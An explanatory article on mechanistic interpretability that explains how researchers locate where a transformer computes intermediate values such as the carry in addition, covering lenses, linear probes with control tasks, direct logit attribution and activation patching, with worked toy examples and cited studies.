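# Locating where in a transformer a computation happens, and finding the shortcuts that sit beside a partly learned algorithm

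## What it means for a computation to happen at a layer

A transformer, the type of neural network used in nearly all large language models, processes text in a fixed series of stages called layers. Training sets the billions of numbers inside such a model, and no engineer chooses what any particular layer will do. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to identify the steps by which a trained network produces an output. Much of the work is localisation, which means claiming that a specific component (a layer or part of one) carries out a specific step on a specific set of inputs. An example would be "The MLP in layer 12 computes the carry when this model adds two-digit numbers." Stating such a claim exactly takes some care, because a value can be present at a layer that neither computed it nor uses it.

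### The parts of a transformer

A model receives text as tokens, short pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. The prompt "47+38=" might come to six tokens, one per character, though some models pack several digits into one token. Each token has a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and this vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the description of the residual stream that the field still uses: every layer takes the running vector at each position as input and adds its own output back to it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, layer l performs the update

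h_l = h_(l−1) + Attn_l + MLP_l

Here h_l is the residual stream after layer l, Attn_l is the output of the layer's attention block, and MLP_l is the output of its multilayer perceptron. Attention runs first, and the MLP's input is the stream with the attention output added.

Attention moves information between positions. An attention block has several heads that run in parallel. At each position, a head takes a weighted average of vectors derived from that position and the earlier ones, transforms the average and adds the result to the stream. In a language model, no position has access to later ones, so the vector at the "7" can't hold anything about 38. The vector at the "=" holds nothing about either number until a head adds that information.

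The MLP works on each position separately. In its classic form it computes W_2 σ(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2, where h is the vector at that position, the W's and b's are learned in training, and σ is a simple nonlinear function, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of the hidden layer, σ(W_1 h + b_1), are the neurons, and there are typically about four times as many neurons as stream dimensions. Many newer models use gated MLPs, or sets of "expert" MLPs of which only a few run for each token, but they still add the output to the stream.

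After the last layer, a linear map called the unembedding turns the vector at the last position into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely that token is to come next.

Applying the update rule repeatedly shows that h_l is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of every attention block and MLP so far. (This leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that researchers usually fold into the neighbouring weights.) This additive form makes localisation possible, because a researcher can remove or replace one term of the sum. An awkward consequence, which Elhage and colleagues point out, is that whatever one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

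### The steps inside 47 + 38

School addition works column by column from the right. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, writes it in three lines. For column i, with digits a_i and b_i and incoming carry c_i:

- column sum: r_i = a_i + b_i + c_i
- result digit: y_i = r_i mod 10
- outgoing carry: c_(i+1) = r_i / 10, rounded down

| Column | Digits | Carry in | Column sum | Result digit | Carry out |
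| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Units | 7 and 8 | 0 | 15 | 5 | 1 |
| Tens | 4 and 3 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The units sum 15, the carry 1 and the tens digit 8 are intermediate variables, values that the algorithm computes on the way to 85. A language model normally outputs the leading digit first, so it needs the carry from the units column before it has written the units digit. If the model represents the carry at all, it must do so somewhere in its activations.

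Intermediate variables belong to a candidate algorithm, and the model may use a different one. For example, someone who computes 47 + 38 as 50 + 38 − 3 gets 85 without ever computing the carry used in column addition. Even researchers who agree on column addition as the algorithm can choose different variables. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a column's raw sum as the sum of its digits without the incoming carry, which is 7 for the tens column of 47 + 38. It replaces the yes-or-no carry with a continuous "carry potential", the total of the lower columns measured in units of the current one. At the tens column, the carry potential is 15/10 = 1.5, and rounding it down gives the carry, 1.

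### Why no layer adds information about the input

The operands determine the sum, so the vectors for "47+38=" before layer 1 already contain, in principle, everything needed to work out that the answer is 85. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) proved that a model's internal vectors can't contain more information about a property of a sentence than the sentence itself does, because processing can preserve or lose information but can't add it.

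In practice a transformer loses almost no information about its prompt. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost surely give different final vectors at the last position, both at random initialisation and after any finite amount of ordinary gradient training. It follows that the vectors at all positions of any one layer together also identify the prompt. In billions of comparisons on six language models, they found no two prompts with the same vector. The proof requires smooth activation functions, and exceptions are possible, for example after quantisation (rounding the network's numbers to save memory) or when two tokens have exactly the same starting vector. The information at a single position still changes from layer to layer as attention brings it in from other positions, but the layer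 as a whole gains no new information about the prompt.

So "layer 12 computes the sum" can't mean that the sum was unknown before layer 12. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply a better meaning. Their example is an encrypted message: it contains the same information as the plain text, but only a reader with enormous computing power can get at it. They therefore fix a family V of permitted readers, such as all linear classifiers, and define the usable information that X carries about Y as

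I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

where H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average prediction error (in log probability) that any reader in V achieves when given X, and H_V(Y) is the same without X. If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary Shannon information and no computation can increase it. If V is limited, computation can. On this account, to compute the sum is to put it into a form that a limited reader can use, and the readers that count are the later layers.

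The two views lead to opposite advice about how powerful a reader to use. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should always use the most powerful reader available, and they doubted whether the exercise was well founded. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) replied in *Conditional probing* that Shannon information was the wrong target, because a code that assigns every sentence its own arbitrary integer has as much Shannon information as a language model's vectors but is far less useful. The reply seems right for localisation, since a reader powerful enough to do the addition itself will find the sum at every layer where the operands are present.

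Linear readers are the usual choice because attention blocks and MLPs themselves begin by applying a linear map to the stream. What a linear reader can get depends on the variable. Suppose that, in an addition problem, attention has just brought the 7 and the 8 to the "=" position and the stream holds them separately. A linear reader can already get the carry by adding the two values and checking whether the total passes 9.5, but it can't get the result digit. The pairs 0+0 and 5+5 end in 0, while 0+5 and 5+0 end in 5. A linear reader scores each possible ending by adding a number for the first digit to a number for the second, so each ending's total score over the first two pairs equals its total over the other two. The reader therefore can't score 0 above 5 for both of the first pairs and 5 above 0 for both of the others. A nonlinear step has to combine the digits before a linear reader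 can get the result digit.

### One MLP that computes the carry

A minimal version needs two ReLU neurons. Both receive the sum of the two units digits. The first subtracts 9, the second subtracts 10, and each replaces a negative result with zero. The MLP then adds (first neuron − second neuron) to the residual stream along a fixed direction that represents the carry. For 7 and 8 the neurons give 6 and 5, so the output is 1, while for 1 and 8 both give 0, so the output is 0. The output is exactly 0 or 1 for every pair of digits.

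The claim "this MLP computes the carry" requires that the MLP receives the units digits, that its output depends only on whether they sum to at least 10, and that later layers use that output to determine the tens digit. To test the last condition, a researcher can run the model on 47+38 but substitute the MLP's output from 41+38, where nothing carries. The model should then answer 75, with the tens digit off by one and the units digit unchanged. A different wrong answer would not support the claim.

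In this toy network, a linear probe could read the carry from the residual stream before the MLP ran. So a researcher who looked only for the first layer where the carry is readable would attribute the computation to the attention block that fetched the digits.

### Readable, used and produced

Three different statements hide in "the carry is at layer 12":

- **Readable:** some reader of a stated kind can recover the carry from the activations at layer 12.
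- **Used:** the rest of the model depends on the carry as it stands at layer 12, so that changing it there changes the answer in the way the algorithm predicts.
- **Produced:** a component of layer 12 made the carry out of other values, such as the two digits, and did not merely pass it on.

Most published results establish the readable claim. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reports that probes, small classifiers trained on a model's activations, detect carries in three-digit addition with increasing accuracy from about layer 14 and nearly perfectly by layer 19. Even this claim depends on the method used to read the activations. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, Wen and colleagues could read the result digit from about layer 24 with linear probes, but only from about layer 30 with the logit lens, which applies the model's own unembedding to earlier layers.

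Reading a value with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it, as Dalton's experiments on the open model Olmo-3-7B illustrate. Linear probes on the last prompt token recovered the incoming carry 71 to 74 percent of the time, against 57 percent for always guessing the more common value. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction, to turn a carry into no carry or the reverse, had no measurable effect on which answer the model preferred. Dalton then copied activations at layer 27 between 64 pairs of problems with opposite carries (activation patching), and the model never gave the full answer that a changed carry predicts. These results don't prove that the carry goes unused. Its representation may be spread over several layers or positions, and a direction that is right less than three times in four is a poor tool for changing it.

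A probe can also fail at a layer whose activations affect the model's answer, so a failed probe is not enough reason to skip that layer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa (2025)* examined vision transformers that count objects in an image. In the middle layers, swapping the activations of the image patches that contain the objects changed the model's answer, although probes found little information about the count there. In the last layer, probes could read the count from those patches, but swapping their activations did not change the answer.

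The claim that a layer produced a value is the hardest of the three to support. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a carry written at layer 10 stays readable at layers 11, 12 and 20. An attention head can also copy a carry to the "=" position from an earlier position, where another component computed it. A first step is to examine what each block adds, separately from the stream it adds to. Wen and colleagues did this in Qwen3-4B and found that the carry's readability rose most sharply in the attention outputs, with the MLP outputs following. They take this as a sign that attention consolidates the carry first. The same pattern could arise if attention only delivered the digits, since a linear reader can get the carry from those alone, or if it copied a finished carry from elsewhere.

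### Partial implementations and shortcuts

A component can pass all these tests on the inputs a researcher tried and still not compute what the textbook algorithm computes. For example, a model that adds three-digit numbers might get the units and tens columns right but carry into the hundreds only when the two tens digits sum to at least 10 by themselves, ignoring any carry from the units. It would answer 305 instead of 405 for 147 + 258, because the tens digits sum to 9 and reach 10 only with the carry from the units.

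The model makes this mistake when the tens digits total exactly 9, which happens for one random pair in ten, and the units produce a carry, which happens for 45 pairs in a hundred. It therefore gets 95.5 percent of random problems right. Its rule for the hundreds carry is a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on common inputs without carrying out the full algorithm. The whole mechanism is a partial implementation, meaning that it carries out some steps of a known algorithm and omits or approximates others. The model is always wrong on this class of problems and always right on the rest, though the test score alone would suggest that it adds slightly unreliably on all of them.

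### Why the location matters

Knowing a model's mechanism makes its failures easier to predict than intuition does. When Dalton sorted problems by carry pattern, accuracy was highest, at 97 to 100 percent depending on the version of the model, on those with a carry running through every column, which one would expect to be the hardest. Accuracy was lowest, at 66 to 74 percent, on problems whose digits look as if they should carry but form no long chain. At one digit position in sums of three ten-digit numbers, Wen and colleagues counted 705 errors by Qwen3-4B, and 657 were off by exactly one. Errors cluster where the carry potential, an internal variable, is close to a whole number, because a little noise there tips the carry the wrong way.

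Locating a computation also gives engineers a place to intervene. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats localisation as the diagnosis made before trying to steer or repair a model. But Barez and colleagues warn that even a mechanism confirmed by intervention may not give reliable control over the behaviour, partly because other components can compensate when one is altered.

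Monitoring requires less evidence, at least at first. To catch arithmetic slips as they happen, Wen and colleagues read the raw sum and the carry potential from Qwen3-4B's last layer, compared them with the digit the model was about to output, and replaced that digit when they disagreed. The share of fully correct sums rose from 28.1 to 32.4 percent. Readable values were enough because the right answer was always available as a check. A monitor for something like deception usually has no such check, and Barez and colleagues argue that researchers then need targeted interventions to find out whether an alarm is false.

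## Reading intermediate values at each layer

Researchers usually start by testing whether a value is readable, because this takes much less work than testing whether the model uses it or finding which component produced it. They run the model on a batch of prompts, save the residual stream after every layer, and apply a reader to each saved vector. One run per prompt covers all the layers, and nothing inside the model changes. This gives them a list of candidate layers for more demanding experiments.

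### The logit lens

The simplest reader is the model's own output map. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, applied it to the middle layers of GPT-2 and called the method the logit lens:

logits_l = W_U · norm(h_l)

Here W_U is the unembedding matrix, with one row per vocabulary token, and norm is the normalisation the model applies just before it. At the last layer the formula gives the model's actual output, and at an earlier layer it gives the output the model would produce if the remaining layers added nothing.

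For "47+38=", the natural place to read is the "=", where the next token should be "8". Without the carry, the tens digit would be 7, so a researcher can record the scores of "7" and "8" there after every layer. If 7 leads in the middle layers and 8 overtakes it later, the carry probably enters the answer around the layer where that happens.

The method assumes that middle layers represent a candidate token along the same direction as the last layer does. Training doesn't force this, and *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Furman and colleagues, 2023) found that the logit lens gave implausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The method can also show only values that have a token, and the carry has no token of its own. If a model stored the carry along the direction for "1", the obvious candidate, it would raise the score of a wrong answer.

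### Direct logit attribution

Because the final vector is a sum of component outputs, the final score is a sum too. Direct logit attribution uses this to give each component its share. Let u_8 and u_7 be the rows of W_U for "8" and "7". Then

logit(8) − logit(7) = Σ_c (u_8 − u_7) · o_c

where o_c is the output of component c at the "=" position, and the sum also includes the token's starting vector. The final normalisation divides the whole vector by a single number. Researchers save that number from the run and divide every o_c by it, which keeps the sum exact.

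Take an invented model with three layers and a residual stream of only three dimensions, where u_8 − u_7 = (1, −2, 0.5). If the MLP in layer 2 outputs (2, −0.2, 0.4), its share is 2 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 2.6. Doing the same for every component might give:

| Component | Share of logit(8) − logit(7) | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting vector | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Layer 1 attention | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Layer 1 MLP | +0.2 | 0.1 |
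| Layer 2 attention | +0.4 | 0.5 |
| Layer 2 MLP | +2.6 | 3.1 |
| Layer 3 attention | −0.3 | 2.8 |
| Layer 3 MLP | +0.7 | 3.5 |

The total of 3.5 means the model gives "8" about 33 times the probability of "7". The logit lens would show the same running total at each stage if the normalisation number were held fixed, so the two methods present the same information differently.

"8" is compared with "7" because "7" is the tens digit without the carry, so the difference isolates the carry's effect on that digit. Comparing "8" with "2" would mostly measure the effect of whichever components add 4 and 3.

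The method counts only what a component adds directly to the output scores and ignores what it supplies to later components. The 2.6 for the layer 2 MLP therefore doesn't establish that this MLP computes the carry. The layer 1 MLP, with a share of only 0.2, might compute the carry, and the layer 2 MLP might only turn it into a preference for 8. Ignoring indirect effects is a serious weakness when the target is an intermediate variable, which by definition affects the answer through later steps.

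### Lenses that correct for changes of representation

Belrose and colleagues dealt with the mismatch between layers by training a correction for each one. Their tuned lens is

logits_l = W_U · norm(A_l h_l + b_l)

with the matrix A_l and the vector b_l trained so that the resulting predictions match the model's final predictions as closely as possible. This assumes that a linear map plus an offset is enough to translate a layer's representation. It also takes the final prediction as the target at every layer, which is awkward for anyone looking for the steps before it.

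The Anthropic paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the tuned lens going wrong. One prompt requires the model to identify Mars in order to answer "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from 38 percent of the model's depth onward, and "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks. In roughly the first third of the model, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from the offset b_l, which is the same for every input.

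Their alternative, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, replaces the trained correction with a measured one. A Jacobian is a matrix recording how much each entry of one vector changes when each entry of another changes slightly. For each layer they computed

J_l = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t

over 1,000 text sequences, all positions t, and all positions t′ from t onward. The readout is then softmax(W_U · norm(J_l h_l)), where softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Setting J_l to the identity matrix gives back the logit lens. The J-lens assumes that a vector's effect on the output is roughly linear and similar enough across contexts for an average to be meaningful. Like the other lenses, it is limited to single tokens in its basic form.

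Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens ranked those concepts higher than the other two lenses did on all six sets, with a large margin on order-of-operations arithmetic, and the tuned lens came last. They also asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence. The J-lens showed "nine" at middle layers and "seven" at later ones, and the logit lens also showed both.

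*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, by a self-described beginner, reports that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small. This is little evidence about intermediate values, because the test measured how well each lens predicted upcoming tokens, and Gurnee and colleagues had already found the J-lens worst of the three at matching the model's next-token predictions. The test also shows a problem with scoring by rank. One modified J-lens seemed to win at 7 of the 11 layers, but across 60 prompts its top guess was always one of nine filler tokens, such as commas and spaces. Common tokens rank well whatever the vector contains, so it is worth looking at the tokens as well as the score.

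J-lens readouts are mostly noise in about the first third of the model. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* attributes part of this to errors that build up as gradients pass back through many layers. The R-lens reduces these errors by treating some nonlinear factors as constants when computing the gradients. On "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens showed "Japan" at the "sushi" token from layer 2, while the J-lens showed it only from layer 14. Only the lens changed, so this gap is a good reason not to treat the first layer where a lens shows a value as the layer that computed it. The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest models tested.

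### Probes and their controls

A probe can look for a variable that has no token, such as the carry. The linear version is

ŷ = g(W h_l + b)

where g turns the scores into probabilities, and W and b come from training on labelled examples. To look for the carry into the tens column, a researcher generates a few thousand addition problems, labels each by calculating the carry, and saves the activations at one position. They then train a separate probe for each layer and test it on problems left out of the training.

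In "47+38=", the "8" is the first token whose vector can contain both units digits. A model might compute the carry there and copy it to the "=" several layers later, in which case probing only at the "=" would place the computation at too late a layer. Probing every position from the "8" onward is safer. Earlier positions are a useful check, because the carry can't be determined for certain there.

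A carry probe can guess well from a single digit. With random digits, always answering "no carry" is right 55 percent of the time, and answering "carry" only when the first number's units digit is above 5 is right 75 percent of the time. A probe therefore has to beat 75 percent before its accuracy is evidence that it picks up more than one digit. Dalton's carry probes on Olmo-3-7B scored just under 75 percent, so they may have picked up little more than one digit, although the mix of problems was slightly different.

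A linear probe is the better default, since a nonlinear one, such as a small MLP, may do the arithmetic itself. If the nonlinear probe recovers the result digit and the linear one doesn't, this shows only that the digit can be computed from the probed vector.

Hewitt and Liang proposed **control tasks** in 2019 to measure how much of a probe's score comes from the probe's own capacity to learn. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting them routinely. For addition, one could give each of the 100 pairs of units digits a random but fixed label and train an identical probe on those labels. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. A probe that can memorise 100 pairs will do well on both, so its selectivity will be close to zero.

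A control can overturn a probing result. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) trained MLP probes on six models to recover the typical colour of a named object. The right colour was among the probe's top ten guesses 82 to 88 percent of the time, but identical probes trained on shuffled labels scored 88 to 99 percent. Both scores are high because ten guesses cover most of the common colour words, whatever the object.

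### Reading a value that the model doesn't use

Even a perfect probe with a good control can find a carry that the model doesn't use to compute the answer. For example, a model that computes 47 + 38 as 50 + 38 − 3 doesn't need the carry, but a linear probe can still decode it if the residual stream holds both units digits.

One way to test for this is amnesic probing, which removes the probe's direction w from the activation and measures whether the model's behaviour changes:

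h′ = h − (h · w / |w|²) w

A large drop in performance is evidence that the model needed the information, provided the removal didn't damage anything else. The absence of a drop is weaker evidence that the model didn't need it, as Barez and colleagues point out, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

Lens readouts need the same caution. Gurnee and colleagues swapped one concept's J-lens direction for another's inside the model to see whether the answer would change to match. This worked in 42 of 48 trials for facts about countries, but in none of 48 for relations between numbers, where doubling the strength of the swap often produced the new answer. An arithmetic value that shows up clearly in the J-lens may therefore still need much more testing.

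### Missing a value that drives the output

A lens can also miss information that the model is using. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in British spelling and asked for the next word. The model continued with "colour", so it was using the dialect, but the dialect's name barely appeared in the J-lens. When they asked the model to name the dialect, the name appeared at several positions in the same passage.

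Nadaf studied this problem on a larger scale using function vectors. A function vector is a direction that, when added to the residual stream, makes a model perform a task, such as giving a word's antonym. Nadaf computed each one by averaging activations over 15 prompts with worked examples of the task and subtracting the average over 15 prompts without examples. The study covered 12 tasks on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, for 72 combinations of task and model.

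For each combination Nadaf measured how often the vector led the model to the right answer, and how often the logit lens placed that answer in its top ten at the best layer. The lens readings came from prompts without examples and without the added vector. Counting anything above 10 percent as success gave this split:

| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logit lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
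| Logit lens doesn't find it | 10 | 1 |

Nadaf had expected the opposite, that the lens would find answers the vector couldn't make the model give. The most striking of the ten cases is naming capital cities with the base version of Llama. Adding the vector at layer 4 gave 88 percent accuracy, while the lens did best at layer 32, where it found the capital 5.6 percent of the time. A simplified tuned lens, which could only rescale and shift each dimension, closed just one of 14 such gaps (this check counted 14 cases, while the main comparison has ten). MLP probes that passed their controls recovered the answer in five of the ten cases. For the first letter of a word in instruction-tuned Gemma, the probe reached 91 percent, against 35 percent for its control and 8 percent for the logit lens.

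Some of this gap probably comes from the scoring. Steering counted as a success if the answer appeared anywhere in the next few tokens, usually up to five, but the lens score counted only one particular token in the very next position. Even after steering, the lens's best score for capitals was only 7.8 percent. At layer 32, Llama's last, the logit lens gives the model's own next-token prediction. If the 7.8 percent figure includes that layer, as the unsteered one does, most of the correct answers must have started later or with a different token from the one Nadaf was checking for. The successful MLP probes don't remove this doubt, because a probe learns whatever token the labels use. They also don't show that the information is nonlinear, since Nadaf didn't try a linear probe.

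The readings of the function vectors themselves are more convincing. Nadaf applied the logit lens directly to vectors that produced the right answer more than 90 percent of the time. The top tokens were fragments such as "deo" and "aber", and across models at most 3.5 percent of the top 50 were correct answers for the task. Nadaf explains this mismatch by proposing that the vectors carry an instruction that later layers still have to execute. This fits with the vectors often working best around layers 2 to 8, some 20 layers before answers became readable.

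### What a probe curve supports

Suppose a linear probe for the carry, reading at the "=" of an invented six-layer model, gives these accuracies on new problems:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy (%) | 55 | 75 | 75 | 99 | 99 | 90 |

This supports the claim that, on problems like these, a linear probe can read the carry at the "=" from layer 4 onward. It also shows that layer 4 made the carry easier to read there. The 75 percent accuracy at layers 2 and 3 is what a probe would get from knowing only one units digit, so a reasonable guess is that attention delivered one digit in layer 2 and the other in layer 4.

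If that guess is right, layer 4 may not have computed a carry. Alternatively, layer 4 could have copied a finished carry from the "8" position, or its MLP could have computed one. Probing before and after that MLP helps distinguish these possibilities. Researchers who study how models track permutations also compare the whole curve with the curve expected from each candidate algorithm.

The high accuracy at layer 5 may only mean that the carry is still in the residual stream. Other outputs may have partly covered the carry at layer 6, so the dip there doesn't show that the model has finished using it. Despite the low scores at layers 1 to 3, the carry could already exist in those layers at the "8" position or in a form that a linear probe can't read. A researcher with this curve would test layer 4 first but include the earlier layers and the "8" position in the same experiment.

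## Swapping activations to find the layers that matter

In the invented six-layer model, a linear probe could read the carry at the "=" from layer 4 onward. Activation patching tests whether the model uses the carry to choose the tens digit. A researcher copies an activation from one run of the model into another and measures how the output changes. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) are guides to the method that papers from 2026 still cite. Most of their practical advice still holds, and later work has mainly narrowed what a researcher may conclude from a successful swap.

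### Three runs and a score

The researcher first needs a contrast pair, meaning two prompts that differ in one chosen variable and otherwise match. For the carry into the tens column, one such pair is "49+32=" and "41+36=". Both have 4 and 3 as tens digits, but only the first has a carry, so the answers are 81 and 77. The prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that every position in one has a counterpart in the other, and the model should solve both. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for localisation methods, discards pairs on which the model gets either answer wrong when testing for variables such as the carry.

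1. **Clean run:** run the model on "49+32=" and save its activations.
2. **Corrupted run:** run it on "41+36=" and record the output scores.
3. **Patched run:** run it on "41+36=" again, but replace one activation with the one saved from the same place in the clean run. Let the rest of the network compute as usual and record the output scores.

"Clean" and "corrupted" are only labels here, since both prompts are ordinary problems. The usual measure of the output is the same logit difference as in direct logit attribution, LD = logit(8) − logit(7). The normalised effect of the patch is

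(LD_patched − LD_corrupt) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupt)

Suppose LD is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run. The effect is (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75, so patching this one activation restores three quarters of the gap. An effect of 0 means the patch left LD unchanged, and 1 means it fully restored the clean preference. The effect can fall below 0, when the patch pushes the model further towards 7, or rise above 1.

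The formula also works for answers of several tokens. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which traces how models read values off bar charts, sums the log probabilities of the tokens in each candidate answer and replaces LD with the difference between the two sums.

### The sweep over layers and positions

One patched run tests one place, so the researcher repeats it for every layer and position of interest. In the invented model, replacing one residual stream vector at a time might give these effects:

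| After layer | Last digit of first number | Last digit of second number | "=" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Two corners of this table are uninformative. Replacing the vector at the first number's last digit in an early layer amounts to editing the prompt to "49+36=", whose answer also has 8 as its tens digit. After layer 6, the output scores depend only on the vector at the "=", so replacing that vector must give 1.00. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) therefore treat patches after the last layer as a sanity check in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* and take their evidence from earlier layers.

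The entries in between show that the information that decides the tens digit moves to the end of the second number in layer 2, and from there to the "=" in layer 4. The probe accuracy of 75 percent at the "=" in layers 2 and 3 suggested that one units digit was already readable there, but swapping that vector has no effect on the tens digit until layer 4. So the sweep is evidence that layer 4 copied something from the end of the second number, though it doesn't show whether that was a finished carry or the digits.

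A full sweep takes one run for each layer at each position. Zhang and Wang (2026) note in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that this takes too much compute in large models, where researchers often estimate the effects from gradients instead. Researchers can also save runs by starting with a coarse search. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes a sanity check, then a sweep over layers, then one over positions, with adjustable step sizes.

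### Why replacing every position restores the answer at any layer

A tempting shortcut is to replace the residual stream at all positions at once and look for the layer with the largest effect. This can't locate anything. Let F_l be everything the network does after layer l. Then

output = F_l(h_l at position 1, ..., h_l at the last position)

F_l has no other input, so if the researcher replaces all of these vectors with their clean values, F_l returns the clean output. The normalised effect is therefore 1 after every layer, even in a network with random weights. In a language model, replacing the vectors from the first differing token onward is enough, because the earlier ones are identical in both runs.

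*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports such a result for TabPFN-2.5, an 18-layer transformer that takes a table of labelled examples and predicts the label of a new row. On a task where the label is a·b + c, replacing the full residual stream after any one layer with its clean version recovered about 100 percent of the clean prediction. The paper calls this "consistent with a highly distributed representation", but the recovery would have been the same if a single vector had held all the relevant information, because the patch, as defined in the appendix, replaces the representation at every position.

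Gupta and colleagues' narrower patches could have failed, so their results do help locate the computation. TabPFN has separate positions for groups of features and for the label. With b corrupted, they replaced the output of between-feature attention at one position at a time. Restoring b's position recovered more than 100 percent in layers 0 to 4, while restoring c's position had almost no effect at any layer. Recovery at the label's position started near zero and reached about 100 percent at the last layer. In another test, with a single new row, they tried all 265 token positions, and only that row's label token restored the prediction. The deciding information evidently moves from the corrupted feature to the label, much as the information about the carry moved to the "=" in the invented sweep.

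On a second task, where the label is the square of the sum of 50 features, swapping activations at any single feature position had no noticeable effect. This is some evidence that the computation is distributed, because a concentrated one could have produced a visible effect. The normalised score was unreliable on this task for one way of corrupting the inputs, which barely changed the average prediction. Dividing by this small change produced large recovery percentages that varied with the random seed.

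### Telling a carry from a raw digit

The sweep pointed to the "=" after layer 4. To find out what that vector holds, the researcher compares the answer after the patch with the answer that each possibility predicts. For a patch from 49+32 into 41+36, these are:

| What the site supplies | Resulting sum | Tens digit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The carry, 1 | 41 + 36 with an extra carry: 87 | 8 |
| The second number's units digit, 2 | 41 + 32 = 73 | 7 |
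| The first number's units digit, 9 | 49 + 36 = 85 | 8 |
| Both units digits | 49 + 32 = 81 | 8 |

If the swap changes the tens digit from 7 to 8, the site supplies more than the digit 2. If the tens digit stays 7, the site either holds only the 2 or holds nothing the model uses for the carry.

An 8 in the tens place still leaves three possibilities, and a better source problem removes one of them. Patching from 43+38 also brings in a carry, but neither of its units digits produces one alone, since 43+36 and 41+38 are both 79. An 8 then means that the site supplies either the carry or both units digits. The units digit of the answer may show which, since the carry alone would give 87 and both digits would give 81. A 1 would be good evidence for the digits, but a 7 would be weaker evidence for the carry, because the model writes the units digit one step later and may read the original digits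 again from their own positions.

A useful control is to patch in activations from a problem with different digits but the same carry, such as 43+35. If the site supplies only the carry, this patch should not change the answer. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) reports this pattern in small models trained on arithmetic. Swaps that changed only the deciding carry flipped only the answer digit that depends on it, while swaps within the same carry class did not flip that digit.

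*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) swaps activations in the sets of neurons that handle each digit position in language models. The base problem is 347 + 231 = 578, and the source is 347 + 415 = 762, whose units digits produce a carry. When the source's activations replace the base's in the units neurons, an output of 572 means that only the units digit transferred, and 582 means that the carry did too. The study concludes that separate mechanisms probably handle the carries.

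In the most detailed recent case, Satariyan and colleagues trained six-layer transformers to multiply four-digit numbers. Each digit of the product is found by adding the incoming carry, which can be as large as 30, to the column sum and taking the last digit. For problems with a carry of 10 in one column, they chose source problems with a carry of 5 and, where possible, the same column sum. They then counted how often a patch changed the digit to the one implied by the source's carry. At the position that predicts the digit, this happened in 46 percent of cases after the third layer, 67 percent after the fourth and 84 percent after the fifth. It almost never happened at other positions. The matching was essential, since in a related check matched sources succeeded 85 to 95 percent of the time and an unmatched average only about 10 percent.

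Satariyan and colleagues acknowledge that when both problems have the same column sum, swapping activations can't distinguish a site that supplies the carry from one that supplies the finished result. Suppose the column sum is 23 in both problems. A site that supplies the carry of 5 gives 23 + 5 = 28, so the digit becomes 8, and a site that supplies the finished result, 28, also gives 8. With a source whose column sum is 24, the carry would still give 8, but the finished result, 29, would give 9. In another column, the carry first took effect at the neighbouring answer position and reached its own position only in a later layer, so a researcher who patched only the expected position would have placed the carry in too late a layer.

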